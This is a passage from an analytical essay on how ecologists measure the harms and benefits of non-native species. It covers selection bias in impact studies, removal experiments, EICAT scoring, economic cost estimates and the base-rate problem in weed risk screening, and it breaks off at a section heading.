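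The gains in species numbers are real. *Species invasions exceed extinctions on islands worldwide* is the title of a 2002 study of plants and birds by Sax and two colleagues, and islands are where non-native species have done the most damage. Cassini also describes work by Thomas and Palmer, who found that non-native plants had no negative effect on the British flora at a large scale, and that native and non-native plants were both responding mainly to other changes in the environment. Briggs argues that native species usually adjust to newcomers by sharing habitats or using a narrower range of them, and that outside islands the added species tend to make ecosystems more productive and stable.

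These findings are strong evidence against the old idea that a place has room for only a limited number of species, so each newcomer must displace a native one. They also undermine Alyokhin's claim that every establishment of a non-native species "inevitably decreases global diversity", at least if he meant the number of species, because a newcomer that drives nothing extinct leaves the global total unchanged.

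But regional gains can't make up for a global loss. Bringing a plant to a new island adds no species to the world, so it can't offset the extinction of a plant that lived only there. Sagoff's complaint about circular definitions doesn't help the critics here, because the total in the example falls from 20 to 16 even though every species is counted equally, whatever its origin.

The islands have also become more alike, a change ecologists call biotic homogenization. Roy and colleagues describe it as a major negative impact of invasive species. Gurevitch and Padilla, who were sceptical about extinctions, agreed that most ecologists wouldn't accept five widespread newcomers as compensation for five species found nowhere else. Thompson and Davis, cited by Cassini, respond that common species are spreading and rare ones disappearing whether they are native or not. If so, keeping out foreign species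 would slow homogenization but not stop it. Whether homogenization is bad depends partly on what people value. Someone who wants more plant species near her home might be pleased with 13, while someone who cares about the variety of life on Earth would regret the loss of four.

Timing is a further difficulty for critics, because botanists can add a new plant to a region's list as soon as it establishes, but the plants it harms may take centuries to die out. Old trees can live on long after their seedlings have stopped surviving, and scattered populations can disappear one by one. Ecologists call these expected but delayed losses an extinction debt. Today's lists could therefore show all the gains from introductions but only some of the losses.

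This reply is hard to test, because a native plant that survives could be coping well or dying out slowly. Gurevitch and Padilla mention that strawberry guava in Madagascar has changed the mix of plants in forests that people disturbed as long as 150 years ago, but has not eliminated any native plant species. Even 150 years could be too short for trees to die out. Downey and Richardson found 196 species on the Red List that foreign plants threatened, and for 17 of them the entries described no other threat. These 17 would be good species to watch, because their losses would be harder to blame on grazing or land clearing.

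Most cases will be less clear. *Xylosma crenatum*, a tree that grows only on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, had fewer than 20 known individuals when Gurevitch and Padilla wrote about it. It still counted as one species in the island's total, the same as the most common weed. Experts had blamed competition from non-native plants for its decline, but livestock and feral pigs had also damaged its habitat, and it reproduces slowly. If it dies out, non-native plants will probably be listed as a contributing cause, but people could still dispute whether it would have survived without them.

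## Whether impact studies pick out the worst cases

Ecologists have measured the effects of only a small fraction of non-native species, and they didn't choose those species at random. If they mostly study plants that are already notorious, this selection bias can make the average effect they find much too high for non-native plants in general, even if each study is accurate.

### Accurate studies and a wrong average

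An ecologist with money for two summers of fieldwork has good reasons to study a plant that local managers already worry about. She will probably work where it grows thickly, since she'd be unlikely to detect any effect of a few scattered stems. She will also measure things she expects the plant to change, such as the number of native species growing beneath it. These choices are sensible for learning what a dense stand of that weed does, but they become a problem when someone averages hundreds of such studies and applies the result to all non-native plants.

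An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a region has 100 non-native plant species. Ten notorious ones reduce the number of native species in a plot by 40 percent, and the other 90 reduce it by 2 percent. The average for all 100 is

(10 × 40 + 90 × 2) ÷ 100 = 5.8 percent

If researchers study eight of the notorious plants and two of the others, they get

(8 × 40 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 32.4 percent

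The choice of sites can widen the gap. Suppose the notorious plants cause a 40 percent loss only in dense stands, which make up a tenth of the places where they grow, and a 5 percent loss elsewhere. Their average effect is then 8.5 percent, and the average for all 100 species falls to about 2.7 percent. Researchers who worked only in dense stands would still report 32.4 percent, about 12 times the true average, even if all their measurements were correct.

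### The evidence on plants

Vilà, Espinar and colleagues (2011), in *Ecological impacts of invasive alien plants*, pooled 1,041 field studies from 199 articles, covering 135 non-native plants. They found a significant effect in 11 of 24 types of impact, though the effects varied a good deal in size and direction. On average, invaded places had fewer plant species. According to a summary by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), animals were 17 percent less abundant in invaded places, while the plant community as a whole produced 56.8 percent more biomass. Effects on nutrient cycling were relatively small. Effects did not differ significantly between islands and mainlands, as in Paolucci and colleagues' work on predators and plant-eaters.

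The loss of plant species is easier to call a harm than the extra biomass, and critics have examined that loss most closely.

Guerin, Martín-Forés and colleagues (2017), in *The biodiversity impacts of non-native species*, checked why researchers had chosen to study each plant. They obtained 198 of the papers that Vilà and colleagues had used. In 70 percent, the researchers wrote that the plant had major known or suspected impacts, or that people already considered it a problem. In another 13 percent, they described it as dominant at the study site or more widely. Only 16 percent had picked the plant for more incidental reasons or were neutral about its effects. The remaining two papers were about native species.

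Vilà and colleagues had warned that ecologists understood the impacts of "relatively few dominant non-native species". The 135 plants in their study are about 1 percent of the 14,000 that Pyšek and colleagues count as established somewhere outside their native range. But Guerin and colleagues complain that Vilà's paper mostly generalizes without this warning, and note that other researchers had cited it more than 800 times by 2017. This matters because some conservation agencies treat the mere presence of non-native plants as a sign that a habitat is in poor condition, and so apply evidence about notorious weeds to plants that nobody has studied.

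Guerin and colleagues showed how researchers chose which plants to study, but not how much those choices raised the average. They could have compared the effects in the 70 percent of papers that chose a plant already suspected of harm with those in the 16 percent that chose one for incidental reasons. Similar losses in both groups would mean that the selection hardly mattered. The paper reports no such comparison, so it gives good reason to distrust the average but no way to correct it.

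Invasion biologists had noticed the problem themselves. Kumschick and colleagues (2015), citing a 2013 review led by Philip Hulme, one of Vilà's co-authors, say that impact research covers only some non-native species, in a limited number of regions and environments. They think this may be one reason the dispute has gone on so long, since researchers can't yet predict impacts in general.

In *Current understanding of invasive species impacts cannot be ignored*, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2018) defended using such evidence. Guerin and colleagues had also criticized their 2016 review, in which they concluded that non-native plants harm native neighbours more than other non-native plants. Of the reviewed papers that studied a non-native plant, 65 percent described it as a known or assumed problem. Kuebbing and Nuñez replied that a more even sample would probably not have changed their conclusion. Their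 reply is reasonable, because an unusually aggressive plant should harm all its neighbours more, whatever their origin. But if researchers chose plants that had a reputation for displacing natives in particular, that choice could have created some of the difference in harm between native and non-native neighbours.

Kuebbing and Nuñez argue more broadly that researchers study the species managers most need to know about. In the invented region, before allowing for the choice of sites, the ten notorious plants cause 69 percent of the loss of native species, so someone trying to reduce that loss should start with them. This justifies studying those species, but not applying their average effect to all non-native plants. A manager who finds an unfamiliar plant on a riverbank doesn't know whether it is one of the ten or one of the other 90.

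Some habits of researchers may lead them to understate harm. Ornelas and Lockwood (2017), in *Temporal biases in studying invasive species' impacts*, report that most measurements cover less than a year, which is too short to show whether trees are failing to replace themselves. Working in dense stands could also make sparse populations seem harmless when they are not. Bernard-Verdier and Hulme (2019), in *Alien plants can be associated with a decrease in local and regional native richness*, found that there can be fewer native species even where a foreign plant is scarce. This is an association, so something else may have reduced the native plants, but it is a reason not to assume that sparse populations have no effect.

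### Drivers and passengers

Even a well-chosen sample of species can mislead if researchers only compare invaded places with uninvaded ones, because pigs or cattle may have damaged the ground before the weeds arrived.

Ecologists call an invader a driver if it causes the decline of native species, and a passenger if it only thrives on the disturbance that caused the decline. The two can look identical, but researchers should be able to tell them apart by removing the invader. The native species should recover if it was a driver, while little should change if it was a passenger.

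MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, tried this in a Garry oak savanna, a grassland with scattered oaks, in southwestern Canada. Non-native plants made up 80 to 90 percent of the plant matter there and seemed to have crowded out the natives, but people had also destroyed most of the original habitat and long suppressed fires in what was left. The researchers mowed some plots and weeded others to remove the two dominant non-native grasses, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass.

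With less grass, more light reached the soil, and many other plants, native and non-native, grew or reproduced better. But 36 of the 79 species did not respond or became scarcer. Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, add that most of the plants that filled the space were native wildflowers already growing in the plots. Hardly any new perennials came up from seed in three years. When MacDougall and Turkington sowed native seeds, some seedlings survived even under heavy grass, though more survived without it. So some native plants were rare partly because their seeds weren't reaching the plots.

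MacDougall and Turkington also found that broad-leaved and woody plants, which resemble the grasses least, responded most when the grasses were removed. If the grasses had become dominant by being better at taking up light, water and nutrients, their removal should have helped similar plants most. They inferred that the long absence of fire had given the grasses their advantage, and that the passenger model explained this dominance better.

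The word "passenger" oversimplifies that conclusion. If 36 of the 79 species gained nothing, the other 43 presumably did better without the grasses, and MacDougall and Turkington called the grasses' combined effects substantial. Didham and colleagues think most cases lie between the two models, with disturbance and invasion each adding to the damage or making the other worse. They mention a non-native gecko in Hawaii that outcompeted a resident one only where people had changed the habitat so that insects gathered in clumps, so the effect depended on both the invader and the disturbance.

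Removal experiments can also miss harm that is irreversible. If an invader has already wiped out a native plant and no seeds remain, removing the invader won't bring the plant back, and the invader will appear not to have caused the loss. On Guam, killing every brown tree snake would not restore the flycatcher, although the snakes were the most likely cause of its extinction. A recovery is good evidence that the invader was holding native species back, but a failure to recover can mean either that the invader was harmless or that the researchers removed it too late.

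Gonzales and Arcese (2008) later studied the same kind of meadow. In *Herbivory more limiting than competition on early and established native plants in an invaded meadow*, they reported that animals eating the native plants held them back more than competition did, so pulling up grass alone would have missed the larger problem. In *Using Management to Determine Drivers of Alien Plant Invasion and Limits to Native Restoration* (2015), Smith and colleagues found that the invader itself mattered more. They tried to restore native vegetation where an invasive broad-leaved plant was growing, and when their attempts to control it failed, restoration suffered whether or not they had planted native species. Bauer, who reviewed the two models, accepts that some invasive plants are easy to classify as one or the other, but others fit neither neatly.

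Removal experiments support the critics' suspicion that ecologists have sometimes blamed invaders for damage done by something else. They don't show that invaders are generally passengers, and researchers choose the sites for these experiments too. The Garry oak meadows no longer burned and had lost most of their area, so an invader there was unusually likely to be a passenger.

### A random sample of the British countryside

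Researchers can avoid choosing notorious species and heavily invaded sites by surveying a whole country. Thomas and Palmer (2015), in *Non-native plants add to the British flora without negative consequences for native diversity*, used the Countryside Survey, in which botanists recorded plants at randomly chosen sites across Britain. They compared plant records from 479 sites in 1990 and 2007 to look for an extinction debt.

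Thomas and Palmer reasoned that if non-native plants were slowly crowding out native ones, the non-natives should still be increasing faster, and places that gained non-native species should be losing native species. But they found no significant difference between native and non-native plants in how their ranges or cover changed, and sites that gained more non-native species also tended to gain more native ones. The 50 most widespread plants were all native, and the total increase in cover by native plants was 9.6 times the increase by non-native ones. Thomas and Palmer concluded that nitrogen pollution, land management and climate were changing the vegetation much more than invasions were, and that people had exaggerated the harm non-native plants do to British biodiversity.

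The ninefold difference is mostly due to the number of species that had increased, 114 native and only 16 non-native. The average gain per species was only about a third larger for the native ones. At the 235 sites that had lost native species, the non-native plants that had increased gained about 50% more on average than the native ones. But most of that non-native gain came from Sitka spruce and oilseed rape, which people plant for timber and oil. This fits Thomas and Palmer's view that land use is the main cause, although that makes no difference to native plants growing under a spruce plantation.

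The comparison of trends also included few non-native plants. Of the 217 species common enough to analyse, 24 were non-native, and only eight of these had arrived since 1500. With so few recent arrivals, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the native plants.

Hulme, Pauchard and colleagues (2015), in *Challenging the view that invasive non-native plants are not a significant threat*, objected to the use of this survey. They value it as a record of large changes in common habitats, but say its random design doesn't fully assess what non-native plants do to native biodiversity. Britain has 1,728 non-native plant species, and the survey plots contained only 81 of them in both years. A survey like this could easily miss a plant smothering a few sand dunes or chalk slopes, or the plant could have almost no effect on a national average.

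Thomas and Palmer take the small number as a sign that most non-native plants are too localized to have national effects. That is reasonable, but a conservationist may care a lot about local effects if a rare plant grows only in the affected dunes. The random design prevents researchers from picking the worst cases, but it also makes them likely to miss those cases.

The positive relationship between native and non-native diversity is also hard to interpret. When a farmer stops spraying a field, the numbers of native and foreign plant species may both rise, even if the foreign plants are keeping some natives out. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how many native species would have arrived without the foreign plants, which they can't learn by counting both. The scale of a study also matters, because ecologists often find that non-native plants reduce native diversity in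 small plots but not across whole regions.

Thomas and Palmer acknowledge that non-native plants can alter local vegetation and that their findings may not apply to isolated places with many species found nowhere else. They make a good case that non-native plants are not taking over Britain as a whole, but this is a much weaker claim than that none of the 1,728 species threatens anything.

### Scoring severity, and species without data

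Field studies measure so many different things that ecologists need a common scale to compare them. EICAT, the scale at issue in the dispute over large plant-eaters, has five levels:

- minimal concern: the species has no detectable effect on native individuals
- minor: native individuals grow or breed less well, but their populations don't shrink
- moderate: at least one native population shrinks
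- major: a native species disappears from an area but could return if the non-native one were gone
- massive: a native species disappears and the loss is irreversible

A species' score depends only on its worst recorded effect, so the brown tree snake would rank as massive for its effect on Guam alone, even if it did little harm elsewhere. Such scores help a customs officer judge how bad an invasion could get, but averaging them would exaggerate the typical effect. The score can also rise as researchers study a species in more places, while further studies that find no harm can't lower it. Well-studied species may therefore score higher than neglected ones partly because researchers have had more chances to record damage.

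EICAT has one category for species of minimal concern and another, "data deficient", for species with too little evidence to score. Without the second category, assessors would have to count thousands of unstudied species as harmless. The gaps in evidence are particularly large for marine species. Researchers have studied the impacts of only about a tenth of known non-native seaweeds, and seaweeds are among the better-studied marine groups.

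Whether a lack of data is reassuring depends on how researchers choose what to study. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of 100 non-native species are harmful, and researchers have studied eight of these ten but only nine of the 90 harmless ones. Nearly half of the studied species are harmful, but only two of the 83 unstudied ones (about 2 percent) are. If researchers had chosen the same number of species at random, about 10 percent of the unstudied ones would be harmful.

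The critics' complaint about selection bias weakens the defenders' warning about unnoticed damage. The better researchers are at picking out harmful species, the less harm there should be among the species they have ignored. But researchers can only pick out species whose effects somebody has begun to notice. If a conspicuous garden plant has grown wild near university towns for a century and nobody has reported a problem, it probably isn't doing anything dramatic. But a manager can learn almost nothing from a lack of reports about a small marine animal that reached a harbour last year.

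## Whether benefits are counted as well as costs

Even researchers who studied a fair sample of species would give a misleading picture if they recorded only the damage. Martin Schlaepfer, Dov Sax and Julian Olden have argued since 2011 that ecologists record mostly damage. They accept that some introduced diseases and farm pests do far more harm than good, and Schlaepfer wants governments to screen species before anyone imports them. But they think researchers have searched so much more for harm than for benefits that nobody knows the net effect of most non-native species. Invasion biologists mostly concede that benefits exist, but dispute how common they are and whether anyone should subtract them from the harm.

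### Help for native species

In *The potential conservation value of non-native species* (2011), Schlaepfer, Sax and Olden collected cases in which introduced species had served the aims of conservation. The berries of introduced honeysuckle, for example, may feed native birds. An introduced species can also fill the role of a lost native one that shaped the habitat of other species. Schlaepfer and his colleagues expected such benefits to become more common because they thought non-native species were more likely than native ones to cope with changes in climate and land use. They also thought some non-native species might evolve into new species.

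Vitule, Freire and colleagues replied in 2012 with *Revisiting the Potential Conservation Value of Non-Native Species*. They agreed that some introductions help conservation, but said harmful effects were much more frequent. Most published effects are negative even for gorse, the African honey bee and the zebra mussel, which the 2011 paper used as examples of benefits. Schlaepfer and his co-authors had acknowledged that they did not review all the known harms, so their paper can't show a species' net effect. But a count of published effects can't show it either if researchers mostly look for harm.

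A non-native species' benefit can depend on damage it did earlier. In New Zealand, ship rats pollinate some native plants that have lost their native pollinators. The rats did much to wipe out those pollinators, so Vitule and colleagues count the overall effect as a loss. That seems right as a judgment of the rats' arrival, but a manager about to poison them still needs to know about the pollination, because killing the rats won't by itself bring the native pollinators back.

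Vitule and colleagues also doubt that ecologists can predict benefits, citing Flathead Lake in Montana. Managers put opossum shrimp into nearby waters to feed kokanee salmon. By 1981 the shrimp had drifted down into the lake, where they ate the tiny animals the kokanee needed for food. Catches fell from one or two kokanee per standard net to less than half a fish. At one site, the number of bald eagles fell from 639 to 25 because the salmon had gone.

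But people had introduced the kokanee too, early in the twentieth century. The eagles had been feeding partly on one non-native species until another destroyed it. The case supports both Vitule and colleagues' warning about prediction and the claim that non-native species can become valuable to native ones.

They also worry that a favourable review could encourage more introductions in developing countries, where, they write, people often promote them for economic reasons without studying the long-term effects. That is a reason to publish the harms alongside the benefits, but it doesn't change how large the benefits are.

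### Scoring benefits without subtracting them

*The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* (Vimercati, Probert and colleagues, 2022) introduced a counterpart to EICAT for cases where a non-native species helps native ones. Like EICAT, EICAT+ has five levels. The lower levels apply when native individuals grow or breed better, or when native populations increase. The highest levels apply when the non-native species saves a native population from dying out or allows it to return.

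Popular Science's *Can invasive species ever be ‘good’?* describes a case from Japan. Introduced she-oaks were competing with native plants for space and nutrients, so conservation officials removed many of the trees. A native snail had been hiding from introduced black rats under the trees' dead leaves, and its population suffered without that shelter. Vimercati argues that if officials had recorded the trees' benefit as well as their harm, they might have dealt with the rats at the same time.

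Vimercati and colleagues warn against using positive effects to "offset or understate" negative ones, and Lockwood, Lieurance and colleagues (2023) repeat the warning in *Moving scholarship on invasion science forward*. Suppose a non-native tree gives a common finch more places to nest and shades out the last population of a rare orchid. The extra finches do nothing for the orchid, and averaging the tree's positive and negative scores would hide the extinction. But while the orchid survives, managers who could fell the trees still have to decide whether saving it is worth losing the nest sites, and they will decide better if they know both scores.

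### Which species an index should count

Some measures of biodiversity leave out non-native species, as Sagoff had complained. Schlaepfer (2018), in *Do non-native species contribute to biodiversity?*, examined eight indicators and assessments and found that seven excluded them. The exception was the Living Planet Index, where only about 1.5 percent of the populations tracked were non-native. The published reason for excluding non-native birds from the European Union's index of common birds was that they are "an unnatural component that doesn't contribute to the quality of the avifauna". This is a value judgement that readers can't see from the index alone.

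Excluding non-native species can change the results. One global index of biodiversity intactness rises by 10 percent if researchers treat non-native species as equivalent to native ones. The Red List normally excludes populations outside a species' native range, so an animal that is dying out within that range but thriving elsewhere looks closer to extinction than it is. Schlaepfer also points out that the Convention on Biological Diversity defines biodiversity without mentioning species' origin. He wanted assessments to start by including all species, and any that left out non-native ones to be labelled as measures of "native biodiversity".

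Twenty-six invasion biologists objected in *Biodiversity assessments* (Pauchard, Meyerson and colleagues, 2018) that a single combined count would lead to "absurd situations" in which species that cause biodiversity loss improve the score. On the two imaginary islands in the discussion of extinctions, for example, an index of all species would have risen by 30 percent while each island lost two of its native plants. Haubrock and colleagues call such an increase "pseudo-richness". The name is a little unfair, because the new plants really are growing there, but the higher total does not show that the native plants are doing well.

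An index with two columns would avoid this mistake. It would list eight native species and five non-native ones for each island, so readers could see both the gain and the loss. Pauchard and colleagues agree that countries need full inventories of native and non-native species, as long as the inventories record origin. Guiaşu and Tindale therefore go too far when they write that invasion biologists refuse to include non-native species in inventories.

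The two sides still disagree about how to value non-native species. In his reply, *On the importance of monitoring and valuing all forms of biodiversity*, Schlaepfer (2018) complained that Pauchard and colleagues seemed willing to list non-native species but not to give them any weight in conservation targets. He suspected a group of biologists of imposing their own preference on everyone else. Pauchard and colleagues had justified this preference chiefly by arguing that a non-native species can't replace the evolutionary history lost when a native one disappears. People who value that history will want an index of native species, but the origin of trees in a city park may not matter to people who want shade.

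### Benefits to people

Sax, Schlaepfer and Olden extended their argument to human welfare in 2022. They considered only wild populations, leaving out crops, livestock and pets, whose benefits are obvious. In Brown University's *Non-native species aren’t the boogie man* (2022), Sax says that positive effects are "neither unexpected nor rare, but instead common, important and often of large magnitude". He mentions research in which earthworms raised farm productivity by 25 percent, though he accepts that introduced worms can damage forests. New Zealanders put a lot of effort into killing introduced animals, but they value brown trout so highly as food and sport that they have passed rules to protect it. The rules are good evidence that people value the trout, but they aren't evidence of how it affects native animals in the same rivers.

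Lockwood and colleagues answered that researchers had long recognized such benefits and already had ways to assess them, including EICAT+ and a 2019 tool that scores both gains and losses in ecosystem services. They also denied that a preference for native species drives the field. They wrote that invasion biologists also worry about damage to farms and industry and the loss of cultural traditions.

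In *Identifying Key Points of Disagreement in Non-Native Impacts and Valuations* (2023), Sax and his co-authors then attributed the disagreement to different worldviews and perhaps to two gaps in knowledge: how often the net effect of a non-native species is good or bad, and how that might change. The first gap weakens their own side's case as well as the other side's, because evidence that benefits or harms are common doesn't establish whether most of the species responsible do more good than harm.

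### How researchers add up the money

Putting everything in dollars does not necessarily avoid these problems. The most famous economic totals come from David Pimentel, an ecologist at Cornell University, whose team estimated in 2000 that non-native species cost the United States $137 billion a year. A 2005 update lowered this to about $120 billion.

Rats and cats together make up 26 percent of the 2000 estimate and 30 percent of the 2005 one. For rats, Pimentel's team assumed a population of about 1.25 billion, each destroying $15 worth of grain and other goods a year, which comes to about $19 billion. For cats, they multiplied 568 million dead birds by $30 each and got $17 billion. They based the $30 partly on what people spend on birds: 40 cents for each one a birdwatcher sees, $216 for each one a hunter shoots and $800 for each one a specialist rears for release. Using $3 instead would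 cut more than $15 billion from the total, even with the same estimate of how many birds cats kill.

The 2005 paper also said that introduced crops and livestock provided more than 98 percent of the American food supply, worth about $800 billion a year. Pimentel's team did not subtract this from the costs. That was right if the aim was to measure the damage done by weeds and rats, because farmers would grow wheat with or without them. But a reader can't use the $120 billion cost estimate to judge whether moving species around the world has been bad overall, since much of the damage is to other introduced species.

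InvaCost, a public database that researchers launched in 2020, replaced guesses of this kind with a list of published costs. Each entry records whether the cost was observed or only predicted, and whether it is reliable, meaning that someone else could check its source and method. In *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, Diagne and colleagues (2021) counted only reliable, observed costs. These added up to US$1.288 trillion for 1970 to 2017, or about $27 billion a year. Using a statistical model, the researchers also estimated the cost for 2017 alone at $163 billion.

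The filters matter because many published costs are hard to verify. *Massive yet grossly underestimated global costs of invasive insects* found 86 estimates of the damage insects do to goods and services, and classed only 47 as reproducible. It found just one reproducible study of the cost of losing services such as pollination. That study covered two introduced wasps in New Zealand and found that damage mainly from reduced pollination was about as large as the direct costs to goods and services. Strict selection therefore excludes most of the evidence about some kinds of damage along with the unreliable estimates.

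Gaps in the records also lower the total. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* mentions internal reports that outsiders can't easily get, especially in poor and non-English-speaking countries. *Biological Invasion Data Gaps in China* adds that many assessments don't cover every part of the economy that a species affects.

In 2023 IPBES estimated that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019, and that the cost had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970. Some of this growth could come from researchers reporting more costs, since the field grew quickly over the same period.

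In *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs of biological invasions*, Ismael Soto and colleagues (2025) studied 162 species with reliable cost records. They predicted what each species costs in countries where it lives but nobody has reported a cost, based on factors such as the size of the economy, the area of farmland and how well the environment suits the species. Their estimate was 1,646 percent higher than the recorded costs.

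With an increase of that size, about 94 percent of the new total is predicted. The method is a sensible way to estimate costs in countries that have never funded research on them. But some countries may have no reported cost because the species does little damage there, and a prediction based on countries with known damage will then be too high. Impact studies have the same selection bias in the species they cover.

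### Costs without benefits

In 2022 Demetrio Boltovskoy and colleagues, including Guiaşu and Schlaepfer, argued that totals of this kind are misleading because they ignore economic benefits and mix the cost of real damage with other spending, including money for control programmes that were unnecessary or did harm. They wanted economists to compare likely outcomes with and without a species, and to count gains as well as losses.

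The objection to counting control spending as damage is sound, since a government that wastes a million dollars digging up a harmless plant has not shown that the plant did a million dollars of damage. But excluding that spending would not change the global total much. IPBES attributed only 8 percent of its estimate to management, and without that share the estimate would still be about $389 billion.

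The missing benefits could matter more. *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* explains that the database leaves out income from using invasive species because such cases were relatively few and outside its scope. But the database searches did not include the word "benefits", so it is not surprising that they found few such cases. The paper suggests a twin project on benefits, which would be a much better way to find out how common they are.

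The fullest reply to Boltovskoy and Sax is *Benefits do not balance costs of biological invasions*, by Carneiro, Hulme and colleagues. They accept that some invasive species bring benefits but argue that these are much smaller than the costs, which by then totalled more than US$2 trillion in InvaCost. They also cite IPBES's count of 3,783 effects of invasive species on people's quality of life, more than 85 percent of them negative. In reports from some Indigenous peoples and local communities, 92 percent of the effects on nature were negative.

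These percentages count effects without measuring their size, but the reports from communities are useful because they are less likely to result from biologists' choices about what to study. A bigger limitation is that all the numbers concern invasive species, which Carneiro and colleagues define by the harm they can cause. Among species selected this way, costs will probably exceed benefits. Carneiro and colleagues fairly accuse their critics of confusing non-native species with invasive ones, but because of that same distinction, their own figures can't be used to answer Sax's question about non-native species in general. They also concede that nobody has estimated the global benefits to compare with the costs.

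Their other main argument is that the people who benefit from a non-native species may not be the people it harms. Companies that farm Atlantic salmon in Chilean Patagonia profit from the fish, but escaped salmon can harm other people's livelihoods. Carneiro and colleagues call this the "privatisation of the benefits and socialisation of the costs". Even if the total benefits exceeded the costs, the people harmed would still be worse off. However, roads and dams also benefit some people at the expense of others, and governments still compare their costs and benefits. The unfairness is a reason to report each group's gains and losses separately, which requires measuring the gains.

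Benefits can also make a species harder to control. In parts of Asia and Africa, an introduced shrub called mesquite displaced native plants and threatened resources that local communities relied on. People there built charcoal businesses and power plants that use mesquite, partly in the hope of controlling it, but those who earn a living from the shrub have a reason to keep it.

Carneiro and colleagues compare invasions to climate change, which also benefits some people, and doubt that anyone would call climate change desirable for that reason. But economists who study climate change do count gains such as fewer deaths from cold. Most still conclude that warming does harm overall, and they can say so with more confidence because they counted the gains.

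### The Nile perch in both columns

Carneiro and colleagues use the Nile perch of Lake Victoria as an example of short-term profit at a vastly larger long-term cost. Its main effects look like this:

| Affected group | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing crews and exporters | income from perch | smaller catches of some native fish |
| People living around the lake | paid work in the fishery | fewer native fish to eat, and trees cut down to smoke the oily perch |
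| Native fish | more dagaa, a small fish that lost many competitors | loss of many cichlid species |

To put a value on the first benefit, an economist would need more than the price of the catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perch sell for $300 million a year, that catching and processing them costs $200 million, and that the same people would otherwise have made a profit of $40 million from native fish. The perch's benefit is then

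300 − 200 − 40 = $60 million

which is a fifth of what the sales figure suggests. The costs need the same treatment, because pollution and damage to the shore might have wiped out some of the cichlids anyway. A ledger that blames the perch for every lost cichlid would exaggerate its cost in the same way that the sales figure exaggerates its benefit.

The last row of the table can't be expressed well in dollars. As with the finch and the orchid, the gain in dagaa doesn't cancel the loss of the cichlids.

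The balance of costs and benefits also depends on the decision being made. The people who released the perch in the 1960s could have avoided the extinctions it caused, so those extinctions belonged in the costs. A government considering whether to remove the perch today can't bring those species back. It would have to weigh the surviving native fish against the jobs that now depend on the perch, and the better choice could be to keep fishing it heavily.

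## What to do before the harm is known

Managers who have just found a new species have almost no evidence about its effects, unlike a government reconsidering the Nile perch today, which can draw on decades of it. They still have to decide whether to act. Davis and his co-authors want sound evidence of harm before anyone pays for costly control. Invasion biologists answer that by the time such evidence exists, the species has often spread too far to remove. The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof and what managers should do if nobody can meet it.

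Managers who wait for proof of harm will sometimes lose the chance to remove a destructive species, but acting without it can mean spending money, and often killing animals, to prevent harm that would never have happened. Cassini describes evidence of the second risk. After researchers had scored the impacts of non-native birds in Europe, Strubbe, Shwartz and Chiron checked whether the evidence was good enough to justify eradication. In most cases it was weak, often consisting of anecdotes from small areas.

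### Harm that takes decades to appear

In his 2011 letter, Simberloff gave Brazilian pepper as an example of delayed harm. The shrub's severe effects in Florida appeared only decades after people introduced it, so anyone who judged it by its first years there would have called it harmless. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, lists it among garden plants whose import has caused serious environmental harm. Simberloff's source was a chapter by the ecologist John Ewel, who had signed the critics' essay, so at least one of the critics knew about such delays.

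The critics reply that native species can turn harmful later too, as western juniper did in Oregon. That is a good reason to monitor native species, but the two cases call for different precautions. When a foreign shrub first escapes from a garden, managers can dig up a few plants that no local animal depends on yet. To take the same precaution with a native shrub, they would have to destroy something they are trying to conserve.

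A weakness of the argument from delay is that if harm may always be a few decades away, no record of harmlessness can ever clear a species. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, notes that some species may take hundreds of years to become invasive. But a harmless record should still count as some evidence that a species is safe. Suppose that ten of 100 newcomers will eventually do harm, five of them within 50 years. After 50 years, 95 species have done no harm, and five of those still will. The chance of harm for each remaining species has fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent. To do this calculation for real species, ecologists would need to know how common long delays are, and they can't learn that from Brazilian pepper alone.

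### The share of species known to do harm

In its 2023 assessment, IPBES counted more than 37,000 non-native species established somewhere in the world, of which more than 3,500, or between 9 and 10 percent, had documented harm. This percentage could be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that a new species will do harm.

The 9 percent figure is too high as an estimate for all introductions, because it leaves out species that failed to become established. If a third of introduced species become established and 9 percent of these do harm, only 3 percent of introduced species do harm. The count also covers the whole world, so a plant established in 50 countries counts as harmful even if it does damage in only one.

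But the true share of established species that do harm could be well above 9 percent. Nobody has studied most of these species, and some that look harmless now may be in the early decades of a delay like Brazilian pepper's. Among conspicuous plants that people have watched for a long time, the share probably isn't much higher than 9 percent.

### Why an accurate test raises so many false alarms

Even a reliable test for harmful species would flag a lot of harmless ones. In 1999 Carey Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune pointed out that this happens whenever only a small share of the species tested are harmful.

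Suppose that importers propose 1,000 species, that 20 of them would be harmful, and that a test is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds. The results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The test flags 18 of the 20 harmful species, but it also flags 98 harmless ones. A flagged species therefore has about a 16 percent chance of being harmful. The chance is this low because harmless species are so much more common that wrongly flagging 10 percent of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90 percent of the harmful ones. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, used the same base rate with an 85 percent accurate test and found that only 17 of 164 rejected plants would have become weeds.

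The false alarms don't necessarily make the test useless. Let H be the average harm avoided by keeping out a harmful species, and B the average benefit lost by keeping out a harmless one. Blocking every flagged species pays if

18 × H > 98 × B

so H must be more than about 5.4 times B. If a typical harmless garden plant would bring in $100,000, the typical harmful one must do more than $544,000 of damage.

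By the same reasoning, a regulator should ban all foreign species only if H is more than 441 times B, because blocking the 884 species that passed the test would keep out two more harmful species but also 882 harmless ones. If H is between 5.4 and 441 times B, using the test is better than either admitting all foreign species or excluding them all.

This calculation treats all flagged species alike. If the test gives a score, a regulator can do better by blocking the plants with the highest scores and asking for more information about those just above the cutoff for being flagged.

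### The Australian Weed Risk Assessment

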